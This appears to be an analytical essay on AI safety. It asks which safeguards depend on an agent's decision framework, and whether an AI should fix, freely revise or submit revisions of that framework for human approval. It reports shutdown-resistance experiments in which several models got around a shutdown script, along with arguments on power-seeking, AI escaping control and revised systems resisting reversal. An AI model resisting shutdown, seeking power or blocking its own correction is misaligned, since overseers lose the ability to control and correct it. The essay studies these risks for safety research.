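Some methods require no assumption about how the agent reasons. If a system has no network connection, no money and no way to change its own program, these limits hold whatever rule it uses to choose actions. A better way of reasoning could help it find a gap in the limits, such as an employee it could persuade to connect it, but wouldn't create a new one. These methods do depend on an estimate of the system's abilities, so developers who underestimate how much an unknown framework could help it may set the limits too loosely.

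Behavioral testing also needs no theory of the agent. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. According to Thorstad, three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

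Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the models. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. Newer tests include *ShutdownMod* (2026), which can turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pursue goals such as self-preservation as a means to something else.

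None of these findings depends on whether the models maximize expected utility, but generalizing from them requires assumptions. If a system misbehaved in 1% of situations, 300 independent tests would reveal it about 95% of the time, but only if the tests resembled the situations the system would later face. Schlatter's test involved no catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks it reveals little about what a model would do in one. An unknown framework that departed from the standard one only in rare situations would make it even harder to generalize from tests.

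### Predictions of danger

The substitution test also applies to arguments that AI systems will be dangerous. Many of these arguments rest on the idea that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a version of this for agents with randomly generated goals. Such an agent is more likely to choose one path over another if the first keeps open every option the second does, plus others.

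For example, suppose one path leads to outcome A and another lets the agent choose between A and B. If the agent is equally likely to prefer either outcome, it prefers B half the time and takes the second path. When it prefers A, it can take either path, so it chooses between them with equal probability. Overall, it takes the path with more options 75% of the time.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he is skeptical of the argument that optimization will produce such agents. The result can fail without this assumption. For instance, the sophisticated risk-weighted agent in the Allais game paid an extra cent to lock its switch, whereas an expected utility maximizer would never pay to give up an option in that game.

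In expected utility theory, a theorem shows that free information never has negative expected value. This supports the hope that a robot will ask before acting, but also the fear that AI systems will gather as much information as they can. An agent that doesn't follow expected utility theory may prefer to avoid even free information, so a different framework could weaken both the argument for safety and the argument for danger.

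*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training produces an agent that maximizes some reward function over time. For any reward function under which the agent accepts shutdown in a new situation, we can make another by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future reward, it will avoid shutdown under the new function. With nine such states, each reward function under which the agent accepts shutdown has nine counterparts under which it doesn't. If all these functions are equally likely, the agent accepts shutdown at most 10% of the time.

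Thorstad objects to the last step because training in some situations affects behavior in others. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to related work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do. These objections hold under the standard framework too.

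If one of these proofs fails, it doesn't follow that AI systems are safe. The best-case robot, which doesn't maximize expected utility, is more dangerous than the robot that does. Three models also resisted in the shutdown tests, though no one had first shown that they were coherent.

### Building an incoherent agent on purpose

If coherence makes agents dangerous, developers might try to avoid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend considering AI systems that are coherent within each task but not across tasks. Their first reason is that people's preferences have gaps that an assistant should respect. Their second is that researchers have shown that agents maximizing a wide range of open-ended utility functions would seek power and avoid shutdown.

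Suppose an assistant earns up to 9 points for an easy job and up to 4 for a hard one. If it tries to maximize its total points over time, it has a reason to talk its user into asking for easy jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead give it a preferential gap between any two trajectories on which it receives different instructions at different times. It would still prefer to do each job well but have no preference about which jobs it got.

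Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to build this in at scale. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a reward scheme on simple grids. That scheme deals with the length of trajectories, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues aren't sure it would work for changes of instructions.

Yudkowsky thinks a deliberately incoherent agent might be possible, though difficult, because developers would have to overcome two sources of pressure. The first is the optimization that produces the agent. Thorstad describes a game in which an agent can collect more coins by delaying its shutdown. An agent with Thornley's preferences delays it only half the time, however many coins it misses. A developer whose product kept missing such opportunities would be tempted to train the gap away. (The team behind the experiments accepts that it measured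 performance relative to each trajectory length, and plans to test overall usefulness next.)

The second source is the agent itself, which might change its own program or build other agents. An agent with preferential gaps loses nothing by its own standards if it closes them. In a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of its authors concedes that the design doesn't stop an agent from creating others if that looks worthwhile at every trajectory length. The author replies that the easiest agents to create are exact copies, which would have the same gaps, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing to delay its shutdown. This reply assumes the agent is still neutral at that point, and none of the models in the experiments was reliably neutral to begin with.

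A powerful system that runs a fixed algorithm, which Yudkowsky treats as an exception, might resist both pressures. It would stay incoherent, but this would depend on the limits that prevent it from modifying itself.

### Whether the test has any content

A critic could say that nobody can plan for something they can't describe. For any safety method, one can imagine a framework that defeats it, so every method would fail the test and developers would learn nothing from it. Studying imaginary frameworks would also take time away from known problems, such as models that ignore instructions to shut down.

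The objection fails because the test only requires identifying which step of an argument depends on the agent's framework, not protecting against every conceivable framework. The answer differs from method to method. Armstrong's correcting term fails as soon as an agent is slightly cautious or slightly bold. The off-switch result still holds under both of those changes when asking carries a penalty of 1, and under any rule that avoids dominated plans when asking carries no penalty. Limits on access don't refer to the agent's decision rule. Developers can use these differences without knowing anything about the rival framework.

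The test is useful even if no rival exists, because it also shows how much approximation error a method can tolerate. In the off-switch example, asking beats acting by 3, so a robot whose estimate of each option is off by less than 1.5 will still ask. With the correcting term, the margin is zero.

Finally, the test can reveal when several safeguards depend on the same assumption. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both will fail 1% of the time. But if both work only when the agent is coherent, and there is a 5% chance that it won't be, the chance that both fail rises to about 5.3%, even though each still has a 10% chance of failing overall. Replacing one of them with an equally reliable safeguard that doesn't rely on coherence would bring the figure back to about 1%, and the developer could do this without knowing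 what the superior framework was.

The critic is right that the test doesn't determine how much to spend on such a replacement. The 5% in this example is invented, and the agnostic's calculations don't supply a better figure because they concern whether a superior alternative exists. The chance that a particular AI system will use one could be much lower.

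## Whether to fix an AI's framework or let it change

How likely an AI system is to use an unknown framework depends partly on what its developers let it do when it finds one. They could choose among three policies:

- fix the framework at design time, so that the system keeps it whatever it learns;
- let the system revise its framework whenever it judges that another is better;
- let the system propose revisions, but adopt one only if people approve.

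The choice matters most if an AI system finds a better framework before people do, which no longer seems remote. By late 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its systems had produced new mathematics, and Anthropic was reporting that its systems did part of the company's research. Both companies were describing their own products, and outside mathematicians had yet to verify many of the mathematical results. Finding a better way to reason is also a different task from producing new theorems. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but nobody has a similar way to check a framework.

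### A prior that leaves out the truth

Keeping an agent's framework fixed preserves any safety method that depends on how the agent reasons, but it also makes permanent whatever the framework fails to account for.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers only computable worlds. Suppose developers build an agent with the same restriction, and someone shows it a device that supposedly solves the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. In every world the agent considers, the device can do no more than a program can, so it must fail in some cases. The agent therefore gives zero credence to the claim that the device is always right.

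A second agent gives the claim a credence of one in a million and assumes the device is guessing if the claim is false. Each correct answer that people can check doubles the odds that the claim is true. After 20 correct answers the second agent's credence is about 51%, and after 30 it is about 99.9%. The first agent's credence is still 0, since no evidence can raise a credence of 0.

The first agent can still learn to predict the device. The correct answers for the first million programs can all be worked out from the number of those programs that stop. Anyone who knew that number could run the million programs side by side until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. A world in which the device merely stores this number is computable, and the number takes up only about 20 bits, so the agent can find a fairly simple hypothesis that fits every answer so far. But it will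 always expect the device to fail eventually, so it will turn down any project that has value only if the device never fails, however large that value.

A defender of fixing the framework could widen the prior to include worlds with such a device. This solves the first case, but Turing's argument also shows that no program that consults the device can solve the halting problem for all programs that consult it. The wider prior therefore gives a credence of 0 to a stronger device that can.

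Letting the agent revise its prior might not help either. If it evaluates a wider prior by its current one, it will see no benefit, because it is certain that the added worlds aren't real. It would have to judge its prior by some other standard. People can apparently do this, since they can take the device seriously without having planned for it, but nobody has explained how in enough detail to program it.

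### Bostrom's indirect approach

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts decision theory and epistemology among the components that designers may have to choose for a superintelligent system. Epistemology here includes the system's prior and its theory of anthropics, which concerns what an observer can infer from its own existence.

Designers could specify a decision theory directly, or they could tell the system to use whichever theory they would have wanted after long and careful thought. In the second case, the system would need an interim theory to guide its search for the final one. Bostrom also considers starting with a restricted form of rationality that ignores esoteric considerations, and having the system replace it with something more advanced once certain conditions hold. He doesn't think the first design has to be perfect, as long as it is sound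 enough for the system to recognize and repair its flaws.

The indirect approach fixes the question of what the agent's designers would have wanted and lets the answer change. This could help the agent with the narrow prior, because the question is about people and the agent can answer it without believing in the device. The agent might predict that its designers would choose a wider prior, and adopt one for that reason alone. The approach is weaker where the interim theory affects how the agent interprets the question. For example, the agent has to decide which version of its designers to consult, since they might reach different theories depending on how they went about thinking longer.

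Developers may not be able to keep an AI's framework fixed. A current language model has no separate component that holds its decision theory. Even if its developers stop changing the network, the model might read about a new framework and apply it to its task.

### Translating goals

If a system can revise its framework freely, its old goals might not mean anything definite in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies a similar problem, in which an agent changes its ontology, meaning its model of what the world contains. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states of the world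 satisfy its goal.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its own inputs, such as the reward signal in AIXI. De Blanc rejects this because developers care about the world rather than the signal, which the agent might manipulate.

His own method translates the goal. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

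A program looks for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one in the other direction. To test the maps, it translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's prediction. The program runs the same test in the other direction and also compares what the agent would see under each model. It then adjusts the maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

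The fourth column below shows the result for the agent's actual goal. The last column shows the result of the same map for a made-up agent that valued the four old places at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New place | Old place it corresponds to | Chance | Value, if only the right end counts | Value, if the old places were worth 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 100% | 0 | 1 |
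| Third | Second or third | About 50% each | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | Third | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 100% | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. This result was the best of ten runs, and the program found several other solutions that no small adjustment would have improved. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same.

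De Blanc's case is only partly comparable to a change of framework, because his agent replaces its picture of the world but keeps probability theory and expected utility. An agent that changes its decision rule might keep the same picture of the world. "The right end of the corridor" would then still mean what it did before, but the numbers attached to the agent's goals would no longer have the same meaning.

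For example, the earlier orange had a utility of 0.7 because the agent was indifferent between it and a 70% chance of the best outcome. Suppose the agent adopts the cautious risk-weighted rule from the Allais examples, under which a 70% chance counts for only 0.54. The agent will prefer the orange to the gamble if the orange's utility stays at 0.7, and will remain indifferent only if that utility falls to 0.54. The old framework doesn't determine which translation is faithful, because under it a utility of 0.7 always meant indifference to a 70% chance of the best outcome.

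Commitments raise the same difficulty. Suppose developers have trained an agent never to take an action with more than a 1% chance of killing someone. If the agent switches to probability ranges, it has to decide whether the commitment forbids an action with a range of 0.5% to 3%. In a framework without probabilities, the commitment might have no meaning. An order to stop when the operator presses a button would probably keep its meaning better, since it doesn't mention probabilities or utilities.

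De Blanc's method couldn't do this as it stands. It measures how well two models agree by comparing the probabilities they give, so it would need a different measure if the new framework had no probabilities. He also expects programmers to specify a family of possible models and translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on, which they can't do for a framework nobody has thought of.

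De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, but this may not lead to a single correct method. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, suspects that there may be no true answer about whether some of our concepts still apply after such a change. Whether they apply may depend partly on what people happen to be disposed to do. If so, even a very intelligent system that made no mistakes could revise its framework and carry its goals over in a way that people would reject. Carlsmith also mentions an AI system that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and begins to deceive people.

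### Whether people could judge a new framework

Human approval would prevent such a switch only if people could tell a good revision from a bad one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future depends on the answers to many very hard philosophical questions. In a companion post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as what people do when they face confusing questions and have no established method for answering them. How to choose between two frameworks is such a question, because the established methods for choosing are part of the dispute.

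*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways things could go well:

1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers.
2. They solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people.
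4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before space colonization, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AI systems remain corrigible, meaning open to correction by their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right.

The first route amounts to keeping an AI's framework fixed. The next two would make it safer to let the AI revise its framework freely, and the last two leave the decision to people. Dai expects something to go wrong on every route because of competition, poor coordination and people's weaknesses.

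In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah was most optimistic about the fifth route, though very uncertain. Dai answered that a corrigible AI might have to ask its overseers about many things in a fast-moving world, and that the questions could distort the overseers' values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back potentially harmful questions until it and its overseers had worked out a theory of how values become corrupted. More generally, he thought they could work on metaphilosophy together. Dai objected that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem too, so an AI probably couldn't help much if people had made little progress by then. Shah said his view depended on whether a corrigible AI could help with hard philosophical questions.

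They also disagreed about which abilities would improve faster. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah guessed that AI might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress, because people are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement. He called the intuitions behind this guess fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that developers might neglect philosophical ability because the market pays more for technical ability. The question was still open in June 2026, when Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization, interviewed Dai about whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, math and science.

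Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be able to do philosophy as people would want by default, and thinks the harder problem is making them disposed to do it. He also thinks people only need to take the next few steps well for now, without solving questions such as decision theory or even knowing what procedure would solve them. He suggests first building AI systems that don't go rogue, then using them to work out how to handle the subtler questions. It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to recognize that much of what he most fears an AI doing, such as killing people or copying itself out of its developers' control, is bad.

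But he lists decision theory among the possible exceptions, because an AI system with the wrong approach could cause a catastrophe in a conflict or negotiation. He also explains that asking people won't always work, because a case might be too complicated for them or there might be no time. Worst of all, the system might predict that people will give opposite answers depending on how it explains the case. A system that proposed a new framework could face this situation, and its overseers' approval would then reflect its choice of explanation more than their judgment.

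Researchers at MIRI have argued for understanding more of the theory beforehand. In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger says that MIRI studies decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination point to holes in our understanding of good reasoning, not in order to make AI systems follow a decision theory. Someone might build a probabilistic reasoner by trial and error without understanding probability theory, as evolution did, but they would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs were promising or trace a problem to its cause. Bensinger quotes his colleague Nate Soares, who describes building AI as finding the action that makes the world go best. This requires the right account of what would happen if the system took each action, which decision theory is supposed to supply.

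Reviewers who don't understand why the current framework gives the answers it does in Newcomb's problem will struggle to tell whether a new framework gives different answers because it is better or because it is broken. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, includes a section on research that people cannot delegate.

A skeptic in the discussion of Bensinger's comment doubted that such theory would help much in understanding the first powerful AI systems. The skeptic expected those systems to be only moderately more capable than people, and hoped to make them safe by other means and then use them to finish the theory. Carlsmith's plan follows a similar order. Both plans fail if the first systems need a sound framework before anyone can trust their help, and MIRI and Dai fear that they do.

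### Judging work beyond one's own ability

People can often recognize good work that they couldn't have produced. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, builds on this in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. He proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, and that the best of these systems grade the next generation. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

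Errors also carry forward from one generation of a ladder to the next. If each generation has a 95% chance of grading the next one well, and one failure spoils everything after it, the chance that ten generations all succeed is about 60%. In an interview with Adelstein for Forethought, Moorhouse was skeptical that this sort of self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed how people might select against moral reasoning that looked weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Reviewers could easily reject a better framework for the same reason, much as calculating probabilities from negative amplitudes would have looked absurd to Pascal.

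Adelstein prefers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that relies less on human taste. Developers would train several AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in math, science and forecasting, and then trust the best ones on questions that nobody can check. Adelstein admits that the rules that work best on checkable questions might not work best on the others.

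This is probably the most useful test for a framework that changes how an agent forms beliefs, because a better one should lead to better forecasts. But like the tests on current systems, it could miss differences that appear only in unusual situations. Reviewers would also have to choose how to score forecasts. Scoring them by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened would assume that good forecasts consist of probabilities.

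### When approval is worth having

Reviewers can be right most of the time and still do harm. As an invented example, suppose an AI system proposes 100 revisions to its framework, of which 20 are improvements and 80 are mistakes. Adopting an improvement gains 1 unit of value, and adopting a mistake loses 5. If the reviewers approve 80% of the improvements and 10% of the mistakes, they make the right decision 88 times out of 100. But they approve 16 improvements and 8 mistakes, for a net loss of 24 units.

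| Policy | Improvements adopted | Mistakes adopted | Net gain if a mistake loses 5 | Net gain if a mistake loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the framework | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free revision | 20 | 80 | −380 | −60 |
| Human approval | 16 | 8 | −24 | 8 |

When a mistake loses 5, fixing the framework does better than having reviewers approve changes, unless they approve fewer than 4% of the mistakes. When people can undo a mistake quickly, so that it loses only 1, the same reviewers do better than a fixed framework. Letting the AI revise its framework freely could do best if most proposals were improvements, but developers wouldn't know beforehand whether they were.

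Developers therefore have a strong reason to make revisions reversible before relying on anyone's judgment of them. They could keep the old version of the system and let a copy with the new framework give advice without acting on it. Reviewers could then study the decisions where the two versions disagree and check how each version interprets its existing commitments. This is slower than free revision, so a company whose competitors allow free revision would be tempted to skip it.

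The revised system might also resist being changed back. In the off-switch game, changing the robot's decision rule was enough to make it act without asking, so an AI that changed its framework could lose its willingness to have the change reversed. People would need a way to restore the old version without the new one's cooperation, such as sole control of the computers it runs on.
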